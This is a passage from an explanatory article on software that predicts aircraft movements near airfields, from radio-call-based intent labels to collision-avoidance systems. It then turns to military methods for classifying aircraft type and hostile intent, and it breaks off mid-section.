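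When acceleration is zero, the formula predicts straight flight at constant speed, so the network only has to learn how pilots deviate from that. In one scene, TrajAirNet correctly predicted that the second of two aircraft on the downwind leg would fly farther before turning, to leave more space. In another, it failed to predict that an arriving aircraft would take a roundabout turn to make room.

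TrajAirNet doesn't use radio calls, although pilots do. *TartanAviation* (Patrikar, Dantas and colleagues, 2024) extended the recordings to 661 days of tracks and added 3,374 hours of radio audio, of which about 478 were loud enough to probably be speech. The recordings cover Butler and a second Pennsylvania airport, which has a control tower. The tracks come from ADS-B receivers, so an aircraft that doesn't transmit ADS-B may be missing from both the training data and the tests.

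### From a radio call to a forecast

Sangeetha, Chiu and colleagues at the Georgia Institute of Technology drew on the Butler recordings to build a system that does use the radio. They described it in *Language Conditioning Improves Accuracy of Aircraft Goal Prediction in Non-Towered Airspace* (2025) and presented it at ICRA, a leading robotics conference, in June 2026. The system works in three stages.

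A general-purpose speech recogniser from OpenAI, gpt-4o-transcribe, turns the radio call into text. It receives background information, including the airport's name, its runway numbers, common radio terms and 50 human-labelled examples. It also receives an up-to-date list of nearby aircraft, with their makes, models and positions.

Gemma 3 27B, a large language model from Google, uses the text of a radio call to identify the calling aircraft and choose an intent label from a fixed list. For each end of the runway, the labels are taking off, landing, and entering the crosswind, downwind or base leg. (The crosswind leg joins the climb after take-off to the downwind leg.) Four more give the direction in which an aircraft is leaving, and two cover calls that are unclear or about something else. If a Cherokee's pilot reports being three miles south and joining the left downwind for runway 8, the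 label is "entering downwind, runway 8". An aircraft that has been silent for ten minutes gets the label "unknown".

The list of nearby aircraft matters because private pilots identify themselves loosely. A pilot might call the same aircraft "N123AB", "Cessna 23AB" or just "Skyhawk", its model name. If the list has only one Skyhawk, the software can match the name to that aircraft.

**Label and track to probabilities.** A neural network combines the label with 11 seconds of track. It produces a probability distribution over where the aircraft will be 120 seconds later, in the form of a Gaussian mixture:

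p(position) = π₁N(μ₁, Σ₁) + π₂N(μ₂, Σ₂) + … + π₁₅N(μ₁₅, Σ₁₅)

Each N is a bell-shaped cloud of probability centred at μ, with its spread given by Σ. The weights π add up to 1. The distribution needs several clouds because a pilot often has several distinct options. For an aircraft on the downwind leg, one cloud might cover the final approach and another the airspace to the north. A single average would fall between them, where the aircraft is unlikely to go. In training, the network adjusts its clouds to give more probability to the places where aircraft went.

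Sangeetha and colleagues tested the first two stages on 250 recorded calls that people had transcribed and labelled. The table shows how much the background information helped.

| | With background information | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Word error rate | 34% | 61% |
| Correct speaker | 94.8% | 63.6% |
| Correct intent label | 82.8% | 32.8% |

The system got about a third of the words wrong but still chose the right label for five calls in six, because many of the words in a call don't affect its meaning. The 2012 system's grammar fragments would probably have worked poorly on text with this many errors. If each word had a two-thirds chance of being right, "Ground", "push" and an aircraft name of just one word would all be right in only about 30% of calls.

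The system still mislabelled 43 of the 250 calls and attributed 13 to the wrong aircraft. A wrong attribution can cause harm in two ways, because the system gives one aircraft a plan that isn't its pilot's and gives none to the aircraft that made the call.

### How accurate the forecasts were

On one week of data with complete audio, the mean error for predictions 120 seconds ahead was 0.486 kilometres, compared with 1.390 kilometres for TrajAirNet. A quarter of the errors were below 0.160 kilometres and a quarter were above 0.578 kilometres.

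Sangeetha and colleagues cite a proposed safety standard that would keep autonomous aircraft at least 1,500 feet (457 metres) from others in the terminal area. The mean error is slightly larger than that distance. If the software predicts that an aircraft will pass 500 metres from the drone, an error of this size could mean that the aircraft passes almost a kilometre away or hits the drone.

The team also compared several methods on two weeks of data that earlier researchers had used. In the table below, "constant velocity" means a straight line at the current speed. "Nearest recorded flight" finds the most similar track in the training data and copies what that aircraft did next. *GooDFlight* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) is a system that doesn't use the radio.

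| Method | Uses radio | Track observed | Guesses allowed | Error, week 2 | Error, week 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant velocity | No | 11 s | 1 | 4.31 km | 4.30 km |
| Nearest recorded flight | No | 11 s | 1 | 1.99 km | 2.69 km |
| TrajAirNet | No | 11 s | 5 | 1.63 km | 1.72 km |
| Sangeetha and colleagues | Yes | 11 s | 10 | 0.71 km | 0.69 km |
| GooDFlight | No | 40 s | 20 | 0.40 km | 0.48 km |

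Straight-line prediction does very badly, as the shape of the traffic pattern suggests. Copying an old flight roughly halves the error, so local habits are very useful for prediction.

GooDFlight, which does not use the radio, had the lowest error. It learns where aircraft tend to end up from past flights with similar tracks, and proposes 30 possible destinations. It then discards the ten least likely, given the other traffic, and generates a path to each of the remaining 20. Yang and colleagues designed it to cover rare manoeuvres as well as common ones. When one pilot broke the local rules by turning right after take-off, TrajAirNet at first predicted the usual left turn, while GooDFlight's best path followed the right turn.

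The comparison was uneven, however, because GooDFlight used more of each track than the Georgia Tech system and had twice as many guesses. The number of guesses has a large effect on the score.

### Why the best of ten flatters

These systems produce several guesses for each aircraft. The usual score, and the one behind most of the figures above, counts only the guess that turned out to be nearest the truth. For the Georgia Tech system, that means the best of ten:

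error = average over all aircraft of the smallest distance between the true position and any of the ten guesses

A drone in flight can't choose this way, because the other aircraft hasn't flown its path yet. Suppose a pilot is equally likely to land or to leave towards the north. Software that guesses five paths to the runway and five to the north will always have one close to the actual path, so it gets an excellent score without predicting which of the two the pilot will do.

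If the guesses are independent and form a round, bell-shaped cloud centred on the true position, the nearest of N guesses has an average error √N times smaller than that of a single guess, or about 3.2 times smaller with ten guesses. A score of 0.486 kilometres would then correspond to an average error of about 1.5 kilometres for a single guess. Real guesses rarely fit this pattern so neatly, so the true figure could be higher or lower than 1.5 kilometres, but it is likely to be well above the published score.

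The same rule can correct for GooDFlight's extra guesses, but only roughly, because GooDFlight spreads its guesses out on purpose. With 10 guesses instead of 20, its errors would rise by a factor of √2, to about 0.57 and 0.68 kilometres. It would still be more accurate than the Georgia Tech system in week 2, but about equally accurate in week 3.

Yang and colleagues acknowledge the problem, describing the score as an upper bound on a model's performance and noting that straight lines fanned out over a wide enough angle can beat some neural networks. Allowing more than one guess is still reasonable. The 2012 system was right to keep two pushback paths open, and a score that penalized it for the wrong one would favor overconfident predictions.

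A more useful test for a drone would check whether the software's probabilities are accurate. When the software gives a 90% chance that an aircraft will be in a certain area, the aircraft should be there about 90% of the time. Published best-of-ten errors don't measure this, because they count only the closest of ten predicted paths.

### How much the radio contributes

GooDFlight does well without the radio, but its result doesn't show whether adding radio calls would improve it further. Sangeetha and colleagues couldn't test the combination because GooDFlight's code was not public. They did measure what radio calls added to their own system, but the results aren't entirely consistent.

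Retraining the network without intent labels raised the error by 0.598 kilometres, more than doubling it. Keeping the trained network but shuffling the labels at random among aircraft raised the error by only 0.163 kilometres. When the label was "unknown", the mean error was 0.583 kilometres, only 0.1 kilometres worse than with a known label.

Oddly, random labels did less harm than no labels. This may be partly because many aircraft at a small airport are doing the same thing, so shuffling often gives an aircraft a label much like its own. Best-of-ten scoring may also understate the harm, since one of the ten guesses can land in the right place despite a wrong label. The retrained network may also have been weaker for reasons unrelated to the radio. The evidence supports the claim that radio calls help, but the size of the benefit is uncertain and could be much closer to 0.1 kilometres than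 to 0.6.

Other results also fit the idea that plans matter more than recent movement. Giving the network more than 11 seconds of track didn't improve its forecasts, but radio calls several minutes old were about as useful as new ones. A pilot who announces a landing usually still means to land five minutes later. The network's advantage over the version without radio also grew for forecasts further into the future.

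### What the labels leave out

A label records what a pilot plans to do, but the plan often depends on someone else. *Towards Automated Air Traffic Safety Assessment Around Non-Towered Airports* (Darrell, Ghazanfari and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from Half Moon Bay in California. A pilot on the downwind leg announced a plan to "turn base after the traffic on short final". Forty seconds later, the pilot turned in front of another aircraft that was still approaching to land. The other pilot warned over the radio that they might have to abandon the landing, and the first pilot moved out of the way.

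In the Georgia Tech system, the natural label for the first call would be "entering base", which is correct but leaves out the condition, the part the other pilot most needed to know. The system also predicts each aircraft separately. Sangeetha and colleagues argue that pilots take one another into account when they speak, so their calls indirectly reflect the other traffic. This is reasonable when pilots have understood the situation, but the pilot at Half Moon Bay had misjudged it.

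After the flight, Darrell and colleagues gave a language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, the radio transcript, tracks, weather and a chart for this incident, and it correctly identified which pilot should have given way. They also tested six other models on written scenarios with only the radio calls and the weather. These models usually separated safe situations from dangerous ones well, typically scoring above 0.85 out of 1 on a measure that balances missed dangers against false warnings. But the scenarios were synthetic, and experts had checked that each had a clear answer.

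The Georgia Tech system is also specific to Butler. Its labels refer to the two ends of Butler's runway, and the network learned positions relative to that runway, so another airport would need its own labels and recordings. No aircraft has used the system's predictions in flight. Georgia Tech lists extending the system to other airports and testing it in flight as future work, along with software that would let a drone announce its own plans over the radio.

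### Towered and military airfields

At towered airports, the most visible recent progress has been in predicting movement on the ground. *DESCENT* (Prutsch, Schinagl and Possegger, 2026) uses a map and ten seconds of tracking data to predict where aircraft and vehicles will be 50 seconds later. The researchers tested the system at ten large American airports. Averaged over eight of them, the mean error was 38 metres for aircraft chosen at random and 67 metres for those nearest to a possible conflict. Both figures use the most accurate of four predictions.

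Much of the improvement came from choosing the right part of the map. An aircraft waiting at the end of a runway may be more than a kilometre away 50 seconds later, so DESCENT traces every taxiway and runway that the aircraft could reach. In a comparison at three airports, this reduced the error to 63 metres, from 92 metres with a map of everything within 300 metres.

DESCENT's errors are much smaller than those at Butler, but its task is easier in some ways. Taxiing aircraft have to stay on the pavement, and the forecast covers less than half as much time. The tracks also come from the airport's surveillance network, which a drone relying on its own sensors wouldn't have. A single network trained on all ten airports had a mean error of 42 metres and did almost as well as ten separate ones. That is encouraging for a drone that has to use many airfields, but it doesn't show how well the network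 would work at an airport outside its training data.

DESCENT doesn't use the radio, and neither does *FlowATC* (2026), which predicts flight paths in the San Francisco Bay Area. Its designers plan to add controllers' instructions, which they expect to help most at turning points, where the same track could result from several different clearances. *V2TATC* (Brusset and Petit, 2026) provides one of the pieces this would need, software that learns to match a controller's spoken instruction to the track of the aircraft it was meant for. Brusset and Petit have also released a set of paired recordings. These projects return to the idea behind the 2012 system, but with learned networks in place of hand-written graphs.

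There seems to be no comparable public test at a military airfield, even though the Air Force wanted the technology for its own bases. Some of the civilian work should still apply, since military controllers also issue clearances that pilots repeat back. But fighters often arrive in formation, fly fast along the runway and then break away one by one into a steep turn to join the downwind leg. Training data from light aircraft at Butler probably doesn't include that manoeuvre, and some military aircraft don't broadcast the ADS-B positions that most of these datasets rely on. An air force would probably have to record its own traffic and radio calls to find out how well such a system works at its bases.

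## Using the prediction to avoid collisions at an airfield

A drone can use a forecast of another aircraft's path only if software compares it with the drone's own path and decides whether to move. Detect-and-avoid equipment does this job, which a pilot on board would do by eye. It has to keep the drone a comfortable distance from other traffic, which engineers call remaining well clear, and, as a last resort, prevent a collision. According to a summary of one drone standard on GlobalSpec, an engineering standards site, a remote pilot who gets a well-clear alert on a controlled flight first coordinates with air traffic control.

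### From forecast to manoeuvre

Each task has its own protected volume, a region around the drone that other aircraft should stay out of. For collision avoidance, the usual test is a near mid-air collision, in which two aircraft pass within 500 feet (152 metres) horizontally and 100 feet vertically. Katz and colleagues estimate that fewer than one in ten of these events is an actual collision. The well-clear volume is much larger, extending 4,000 feet (1.2 kilometres) horizontally and 450 feet vertically away from airports. An aircraft farther away also counts as too close if it is on a converging path and less than about 35 seconds from its closest approach.

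Airliners carry the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which gives pilots a traffic advisory ("Traffic, traffic") and then, if the danger grows, a resolution advisory to climb, descend or level off. TCAS extends both aircraft's paths in straight lines. If the aircraft would come too close too soon, it calculates the result of a standard climb and a standard descent, allowing five seconds for the pilot to respond, and picks the direction that gives more separation. It then chooses the gentlest instruction that gives enough separation. In an example from Katz and colleagues, the aircraft need 400 feet between them. Limiting or stopping the climb would leave too little room, and descending at 2,500 feet per minute would be more than necessary, so TCAS advises a descent at 1,500 feet per minute.

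ACAS X, the newer family of systems, replaces these rules with a table that its designers compute in advance. They assign a large cost to a collision and small costs to alerting, strengthening an alert or reversing it. Starting from the moment of a possible collision, a computer works backwards through time and finds the expected cost of each action in each situation. In flight, the software weights those costs by how likely each situation is:

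expected cost of an action = sum over possible situations of (probability × cost of the action in that situation)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that another aircraft is at nearly the same height, with a 60% chance of passing above and a 40% chance of passing below. Moving towards it carries a penalty of 100, moving away 5, and waiting a second 30. Climbing then has an expected penalty of 62 and descending 43, so the software waits. If the next measurement raises the chance of "above" to 90%, the expected penalty for descending falls to 14.5 and the software advises a descent. Under the real table, too, it can be better to delay the alert until the right direction is clear when two aircraft are level and a collision is still some way off.

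Neither TCAS nor ACAS X infers navigational intent. TCAS assumes straight flight, and ACAS X adds random accelerations that average zero, so neither predicts the turn at the end of the downwind leg. *Intelligent UAS Sense-and-Avoid Utilizing Global Constraints*, which describes the NASA design, gives the example of a drone on a course that crosses the path of an aircraft flying downwind at the same height. TCAS would call for an abrupt climb 25 to 40 seconds before the predicted collision, although the other aircraft will probably turn to land before the paths cross.

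NASA's researchers wanted to use such forecasts to resolve conflicts 30 seconds to two minutes ahead, with gentle turns and climbs. Five turn options and five climb options at each of six 15-second steps give 25⁶, or about 244 million, possible sequences. Planning turns and climbs separately cuts this to about 16,000 of each. The choice depends on local runways, weather and terrain, so the drone would have to calculate it in flight instead of looking it up. The researchers expected the calculation to take a few seconds, but they had not yet built this part of the system.

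The chosen manoeuvre must also be safe for all other aircraft. ACAS X judges each option by its worst result for any one aircraft, then picks the option whose worst result is least bad. If two aircraft are equally close on either side, it may advise no turn. NASA's interim software dealt only with the most immediate threat and took the first manoeuvre that looked clear, which would be a serious limitation in a busy traffic pattern.

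### What changes near an airfield

The main civil standard for this equipment is DO-365, from the American standards body RTCA. It originally covered drones passing through lower airspace on their way to or from high altitude or military areas. RTCA's *Minimum Operational Performance Standards (MOPS) for Detect and Avoid (DAA) Systems* (2020) included equipment for terminal areas. The next revision, DO-365B, covered approach and departure but not flight in the visual traffic pattern, according to RTCA's *Upcoming Events*. The current edition, DO-365C, dates from September 2022.

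RTCA (2026) listed ground operations, including taxiing, as outside the scope of the existing work and planned two new standards for December 2026. One would cover how a drone should detect aircraft, vehicles and construction barriers on the ground, and the other how accurately it must navigate while taxiing. RTCA planned DO-365D for the same month, to add equipment that uses ACAS Xr, the version of ACAS X for helicopters and air taxis. The version for large drones, ACAS Xu, can advise turns as well as climbs and descents. RTCA (2024) scheduled an update with terminal-area functions for June 2026. These are civil standards, and the US military approves its own aircraft, but a military drone at a shared airport has to operate among the same traffic.

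In the terminal area, the well-clear volume shrinks from 4,000 feet to 1,500 feet (457 metres) horizontally and has no time limit, because ordinary landings would violate the larger volume. Two aircraft descending side by side to runways 1 kilometre apart would be within 4,000 feet of each other all the way down. The smaller volume does not solve the whole problem, because the software still has to predict which aircraft will enter it. On the base legs in the earlier parallel-runway example, a straight-line forecast still passes through the smaller volume. Published two-minute forecasts for a small airport have a mean error slightly larger than the volume's radius.

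TCAS stops giving instructions close to the ground. On the type of airliner in the Washington collision, it blocks resolution advisories below about 900 feet in descent and 1,100 feet in a climb. The spoken traffic advisory stops at 400 feet in descent. The NTSB's *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026) traces the limits to nuisance alerts, which warn of traffic that poses no danger. Aircraft waiting to take off used to trigger instructions in arriving aircraft. Modern transponders transmit whether an aircraft is on the ground, so many of these alerts are now avoidable, but the limits have not changed.

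At low altitude, descending to avoid another aircraft also risks hitting the ground, so ACAS X penalizes instructions to descend there. In a NASA simulator study of ACAS Xr, Rorie (2023) found that pilots failed to comply fully with 10% to 18% of instructions in most conditions. The rate rose to 40% in one hovering scenario, where the system told them to descend at low altitude. A drone that obeyed automatically would have no pilot to hesitate, so its software would need a reliable limit on low-altitude descents.

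### Moving for nothing and failing to move

Suppose a drone is flying north at 50 metres per second on final approach to the left-hand of two parallel runways, which are 1 kilometre apart. A light aircraft at the same height and speed is flying west on the base leg for the right-hand runway. Each is 2 kilometres from the point where their present paths cross, so a straight-line forecast predicts a collision in 40 seconds. In a normal landing, the pilot turns onto the right-hand centreline after 20 seconds, and the two aircraft never come closer than 1.4 kilometres.

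A drone that ignores intent and reacts 35 seconds before a predicted collision will abandon its landing after 5 seconds, when the other pilot still has 15 seconds of ordinary base leg to fly. If the drone slows by 10 metres per second instead, an aircraft 2 kilometres behind it will close the gap by 600 metres in a minute, so avoiding harmless traffic can create a real conflict with a different aircraft.

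Now suppose the pilot misses the turn. After 20 seconds the aircraft should be banking, but it flies straight on, and 20 seconds remain. With the earlier allowances of 3 seconds to track, 2 to decide and 8 to turn, a drone that detects the missed turn has 7 seconds to spare. But suppose its software predicted the turn from the pilot's correct readback of the runway, and keeps relying on that prediction until the aircraft comes within 1,500 feet. The drone then has only 6.5 seconds left, less than the 8 it needs just to turn.

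The drone should expect the other aircraft to turn, watch for the turn, and keep an escape available. If the aircraft misses the turn, the time left is the distance between the runways divided by the aircraft's speed. The drone needs 13 seconds, so at 50 metres per second the runways must be at least 650 metres apart. If they are closer, the drone has to choose before it can see whether the pilot is turning, and must either abandon many harmless landings or accept the risk of an overshoot. Airline crews face a similar problem on closely spaced runways, where TCAS alerts so often that pilots frequently switch off its resolution advisories.

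### When each predicts the other

The example has so far assumed that the light aircraft's pilot does not react to the drone, but in practice the pilot may see it and try to avoid it. Suppose that, 25 seconds into the missed-turn example, both aircraft are 750 metres from the crossing point. The drone turns right to pass behind the light aircraft, while the pilot, expecting the drone to continue its approach, turns left to pass behind the drone. If the turns were instantaneous, the aircraft would meet 15 seconds later at a new crossing point, 750 metres from where each turned.

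Both turns are defensible under American right-of-way rules. An aircraft normally gives way to one converging from its right, which suggests that the drone should turn, but an aircraft on final approach has priority over others in flight, which suggests that the pilot should. The drone and the pilot each made a prediction that was reasonable at the time but became wrong because the other also acted on a prediction.

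Collision-avoidance systems reduce this danger by coordinating. When both aircraft have TCAS or ACAS X, the one with the lower transponder address chooses its manoeuvre first and sends a message such as "Do Not Climb", and the other must pick a compatible manoeuvre. Katz and colleagues cite an estimate that TCAS cuts the risk of collision by a factor of about 8 when one aircraft has it, and about 62 when both do and their pilots follow the instructions. Turns are harder to coordinate than climbs. Two aircraft meeting head-on should both turn left or both turn right, but they should turn in opposite directions when one is overtaking the other. The best choice is less clear when their paths cross, so ACAS Xu has a separate table for that case.

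Coordination also fails if someone departs from the plan. In 2002, two aircraft collided over Überlingen in Germany after one crew followed a controller's instruction to descend, although their TCAS advisory was to climb. The other crew was following a TCAS advisory to descend. Pilots must now follow a TCAS resolution advisory even if it conflicts with a controller's instruction. A light aircraft may not have TCAS, so its pilot can judge what the drone will do only by how it flies. Small, early movements that pilots will recognise, announced by radio, are therefore preferable to a sudden swerve, which gives the pilot little time to revise a prediction.

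### The 2025 Washington collision

A military drone at a busy civilian airport would have to join traffic like that near Washington, where a crewed Army helicopter and an airliner collided in January 2025. The helicopter route passed under the approach to runway 33. Even a helicopter at the route's 200-foot limit, directly over the river's eastern shore, would have been only about 75 feet below an airliner on the normal approach. The two aircraft collided at about 278 feet. The NTSB found that the causes included the Federal Aviation Administration's placement of the route and its failure to act on evidence of the danger. It also blamed the air traffic system's heavy reliance on pilots to see and avoid one another, and the helicopter crew's failure to do so.

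Airplanes and helicopters routinely came close to each other on these routes. Records from January 2018 to February 2025 show 4,067 occasions when they came within 1,000 feet of each other, and 348 when they came within 500. A drone that kept strictly to a 1,500-foot horizontal limit would probably have had to manoeuvre in many of these encounters. It would also have had trouble with the usual procedure, in which a controller asks whether the pilot has the other aircraft in sight and then leaves the pilot to avoid it.

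One controller was handling both the helicopters and the airplanes that night. An automatic conflict alert was audible in the background of 18 of the controller's transmissions during the last half hour, though some of these were the same alert continuing. Earlier research estimated that 81% to 87% of such alerts are nuisances. The system presents urgent and non-urgent conflicts the same way. When the alert sounded for the helicopter and the airliner, the controller took about six seconds to respond, partly because of a radio exchange with another helicopter.

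The airliner was too low for a resolution advisory, so its crew received only a "Traffic, traffic" alert, and they had been trained not to manoeuvre on that alone. Investigators later had two airline crews fly a similar approach in a simulator and told them to look outside for five seconds after the alert. As a result, one captain found the airplane too high and abandoned the landing.

Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology simulated how other equipment would have changed the risk of a near mid-air collision, compared with the airliner's existing system.

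| Change | Reduction in risk |
|---|---|
| TCAS, with instructions allowed down to 300 feet | More than 65% |
| ACAS Xa (for airliners), with instructions allowed down to 300 feet | More than 90% |
| ACAS Xr on the helicopter, airliner unchanged | More than 50% |

ACAS Xa with its present limits would have given a traffic advisory about eight seconds earlier, but no instruction to climb. Better prediction would therefore have helped much less than allowing the system to act on it. These figures come from variations on a single encounter, with pilots assumed to obey within five seconds, and don't show how many extra nuisance alerts lower limits would cause elsewhere. The NTSB therefore asked the Federal Aviation Administration to evaluate lower limits and require them only if they prove safe.

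An alert also helps only if someone sees or hears it. Tablets available to the helicopter's crew could have displayed a warning 48 seconds before impact. But Army pilots said they did not watch their tablets when flying low on these routes, and the crew's helmets could not receive the tablets' audio.

### What military drones do for themselves

Military drones have been able to take off and land automatically for years. In July 2013 the Navy's X-47B, an experimental jet, landed itself on an aircraft carrier twice. On a later approach it detected a fault in a navigation computer and diverted to an airfield on land.

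The Navy's current carrier drone is the MQ-25A Stingray, a tanker that refuels other aircraft in flight. The first production aircraft flew on 25 April 2026 from MidAmerica St. Louis Airport in Illinois. According to Boeing's *First US Navy MQ-25A Stingray completes test flight* (2026), people planned the route and gave the command to start, and the aircraft then taxied and took off by itself. Operators, called air vehicle pilots by the Navy, monitored it from a ground station and could change or abort the mission. They were a human on the loop for flying, which is a separate matter from who may authorise weapons.

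UAS Vision's *US Navy’s First Production Boeing MQ-25 Stingray Completes Maiden Flight* (2026) reported that two crewed aircraft accompanied the drone on its first flight, and that an attempt three days earlier was aborted at take-off for unknown reasons. The drone had made a second flight by July, with its landing gear both up and down, according to Boeing's *MQ-25A Stingray completes second test flight* (2026). These flights tested basic control, so they are not evidence that the drone can find its own way through other traffic.

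Harder work at sea was still to come. Aviation Today's *UAS Integration* (2026) described plans to hand control from shore to ship and to steer the drone around the flight deck with a dedicated control device. The Maritime Executive's *One Step Forward, One Step Back for U.S. Navy's Next Carrier-Based Drone* noted that the programme also has to move to Naval Air Station Patuxent River before it can qualify for carriers.

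If a drone loses its control link, it usually follows instructions that its operators loaded before take-off. It may continue for a set time, fly to a holding point while trying to reconnect, and then return to land. In the United States it can also transmit transponder code 7400 to signal the lost link to controllers. If controllers know the plan, the drone's navigational intent is unusually easy to predict, and they can clear other aircraft out of its way. But the drone may be unable to receive new instructions, and its avoidance system can't protect it if a remote pilot has to choose the manoeuvre.

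Military drones have had accidents both on the ground and in the air. In December 1999, a Global Hawk surveillance drone was taxiing after landing at Edwards Air Force Base in California when it followed a faulty mission plan that commanded a speed of 155 knots. It ran off the pavement and its nose gear collapsed. Better inference about other aircraft would not have helped, because the error was in the drone's plan. In August 2011, a small Army Shadow drone collided with an Air Force C-130 transport over Afghanistan. The damaged C-130 landed safely.

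The Navy has also argued for automatic collision avoidance around carriers. Navy SBIR/STTR Transition Program's *Collision Avoidance System for Operations in Dense Airspace Environment* describes REACT-UCA, software that Scientific Systems Company developed for the MQ-25 tanker drone under a contract that ran to April 2023. A tanker has to share crowded airspace with fighters, and sometimes it must descend through that traffic, close to the ship, to join an aircraft that is dangerously low on fuel. Pilots call this a "tanker hawk". The two aircraft can't keep far apart, because they must fly in formation to refuel.

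REACT-UCA combines the tracks of nearby aircraft and makes a probabilistic estimate of the region each could reach. It uses these estimates to assess the risk of losing safe separation, then refines its choice of manoeuvre based on the mission, the right-of-way rules and how safe the move will seem to the crewed aircraft's pilot. The last criterion addresses mutual prediction, since a pilot alarmed by the drone's movement may turn unexpectedly. The Navy also hoped to reduce the work of operators who would otherwise watch for every potential threat themselves. Its summary lists the rates of lost separation and near mid-air collisions among the measures of success, but gives no numerical targets or test results.

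## How software labels an aircraft hostile

The systems described so far predict where another aircraft will go. Other military software tries to judge whether an aircraft means to attack, with much less help from that aircraft's pilot.

### The cues that air-defence crews use

In the late 1980s one US warship mistook a harmless aircraft for a threat and another failed to recognise a real one. The Navy then began to study how its crews assess aircraft. Liebhaber and Feher, in *Air Threat Assessment* (2002), summarised studies of personnel who had spent an average of three and a half years at sea in air-defence roles. They found 18 cues in use, though each person typically relied on between 6 and 13. Six cues carried the most weight, in this order:

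1. the country the aircraft probably came from
2. its answer to identification friend or foe (IFF)
3. intelligence reports
4. its altitude
5. how close it is to a known commercial air route
6. its radar emissions

The other twelve include speed, heading, distance, recent manoeuvres, the number of aircraft flying together, and whether the aircraft carries weapons. The list does not include the aircraft's response to radio warnings, although warships call unidentified aircraft and ask them to turn away. Silence is weak evidence, since the pilot may be listening to another frequency.

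Crews first guessed what kind of aircraft it was, such as an airliner or a military jet. Each kind had what Liebhaber and Feher call a template, which is a set of cues to check, a range of expected values for each, and a starting threat rating. The rating then moved up or down on a scale from 1 to 7. For an aircraft near a coast, a speed of 250 knots added 0.2 to the rating and 500 knots added 1.8.

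The researchers found no evidence that people switched templates when the data conflicted with the one they had chosen. In about 36% of such cases, people offered an explanation that made the odd reading fit. But one unexpected value among the six main cues was often enough to change the threat rating, regardless of the other evidence.

Liebhaber and Feher also described an algorithm that follows the same steps. Its ratings correlated at 0.71 with those of 17 experienced people, so it accounted for about half of the variation in their ratings. The correlation measures agreement with those people, who could themselves be wrong about an aircraft. Air-defence officers told the researchers that a numerical threat rating would look more precise than it was, so the proposed display used only "high", "medium" and "low", with the evidence for and against each rating beside it.

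### Guessing the type of aircraft

*An Evidential Reasoning Approach for Aerial Target Classification and Intent Prediction* (Bhutia, Kumaraguru and Muniraj, 2026) describes a system that replaces most of these cues with measurements of movement. The system is designed for a combat aircraft that meets one other aircraft and has seconds to identify it. India's Aeronautical Development Agency, which developed the Tejas fighter, funded the work.

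The system first classifies the other aircraft as one of eight types: bomber, multi-role fighter, air-to-air missile, military helicopter, small drone, airliner, civilian helicopter or small civilian aircraft. It uses the aircraft's velocity, acceleration, altitude, turn rate and radar cross-section, a measure of how strongly it reflects radar. The software divides each 20-second simulated encounter into one-second slices, estimates the type from each slice, and combines that estimate with the earlier ones.

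Three classifiers make the guess separately. A classifier is software that assigns an observed aircraft to one of several categories, usually with a probability for each. A simple neural network was right 81% of the time on its own, and a support vector machine, which finds boundaries between categories, was right 76% of the time. Both work from summaries of each slice, such as the average and range of every measurement. The third classifier, a network that processes the measurements in sequence, was right 74% of the time.

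Some types were hard to distinguish because the simulation gave them nearly the same abilities. Bombers and airliners both flew at 75 to 105 metres per second, turned at the same rates and had similar radar cross-sections. Military and civilian helicopters also overlapped. Confusing a bomber with an airliner is one of the worst mistakes such a system could make, so the researchers allowed theirs to leave the question open.

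### Holding belief on "bomber or airliner"

Dempster-Shafer theory is a method of combining evidence that can assign belief to a group of possibilities without dividing it among them. Ordinary probability has to divide it, so a split of 50% bomber and 50% airliner might come from good evidence that the two are equally likely, or from having no evidence that separates them. Dempster-Shafer theory can represent that lack of evidence as belief in "bomber or airliner".

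The software first multiplies each classifier's probabilities by that classifier's accuracy and assigns the remainder to "any type". Suppose the neural network is 81% accurate and gives probabilities of 50% for bomber, 40% for airliner and 10% for fighter. These become beliefs of 0.405, 0.324 and 0.081, and the remaining 0.19 goes to "any type".

The software then checks how well the classifier has separated the two lookalikes. It divides the difference between their beliefs by the total:

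share kept = (0.405 − 0.324) / (0.405 + 0.324) ≈ 0.11

Bomber and airliner each retain 11% of the belief assigned to them, and the rest moves to the combined label "bomber or airliner". This leaves 0.045 on bomber, 0.036 on airliner and 0.648 on the combined label. If the network's output had been 80% for bomber and 10% for airliner, bomber would have retained 0.504 and the combined label would have received only 0.162.

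Next, the software has to combine the classifiers. The standard method, Dempster's rule, multiplies each belief from one source by each belief from the other and gives the product to whatever the two have in common. "Bomber" and "bomber or airliner" have bomber in common, so their product supports bomber. "Bomber" and "airliner" have nothing in common, so their product counts as conflict. The rule adds up all the conflict as K, discards it, and scales up what is left:

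belief in A = (sum of products whose common part is A) / (1 − K)

Discarding the conflict can make two sources that flatly disagree look more decisive than they are. In the invented example below, one classifier favours bomber and another favours airliner, which gives a conflict of 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42. Yager's rule, an older alternative, moves the conflict to "any type", while Bhutia and colleagues move it to the pair of types that caused it.

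| | Bomber | Airliner | Bomber or airliner | Any type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First classifier | 0.60 | 0 | 0 | 0.40 |
| Second classifier | 0 | 0.70 | 0 | 0.30 |
| Dempster's rule | 0.31 | 0.48 | 0 | 0.21 |
| Yager's rule | 0.18 | 0.28 | 0 | 0.54 |
| Bhutia and colleagues | 0.18 | 0.28 | 0.42 | 0.12 |

Dempster's rule would classify the aircraft as an airliner. Yager's rule would classify its type as unknown, discarding the useful finding that both classifiers detected something large and slow to turn. The new rule classifies it as "bomber or airliner".

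On the simulated test data, this raised accuracy from 85% with Dempster's rule to 88%. The software misidentified a bomber in 251 one-second slices, down from 475. However, the scoring counts any answer that includes the true type as correct, so "bomber or airliner" can be correct for either aircraft. Part of the improvement may therefore come from vaguer answers. A vague answer is safer than a confident mistake, but the pilot still doesn't know whether there are passengers on board.

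### Three rules for an attack

The second half of the system judges intent towards the observing aircraft, which is taken here to be a drone. It uses the distance between the two aircraft and three angles that describe where each is pointing. Three rules, drawn from close-range fighter tactics, define an attack:

- The distance between the aircraft is falling.
- The other aircraft's nose points towards the drone.
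- If the other aircraft is behind the drone, their headings differ by less than 90 degrees.

The second rule is looser than it sounds. An aircraft behind the drone can point away from the drone by any angle smaller than its own angle off the drone's tail. For an aircraft 15 degrees to one side of the tail, the limit is therefore 15 degrees. Flying parallel to the drone puts it exactly at that limit, so turning inwards by even one degree satisfies the rule. Oddly, an aircraft directly behind the drone and pointing straight at it fails the rule, because both angles are zero and the pointing angle has to be the smaller one.

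The software combines the attack rules with the aircraft's type to choose one of three labels.

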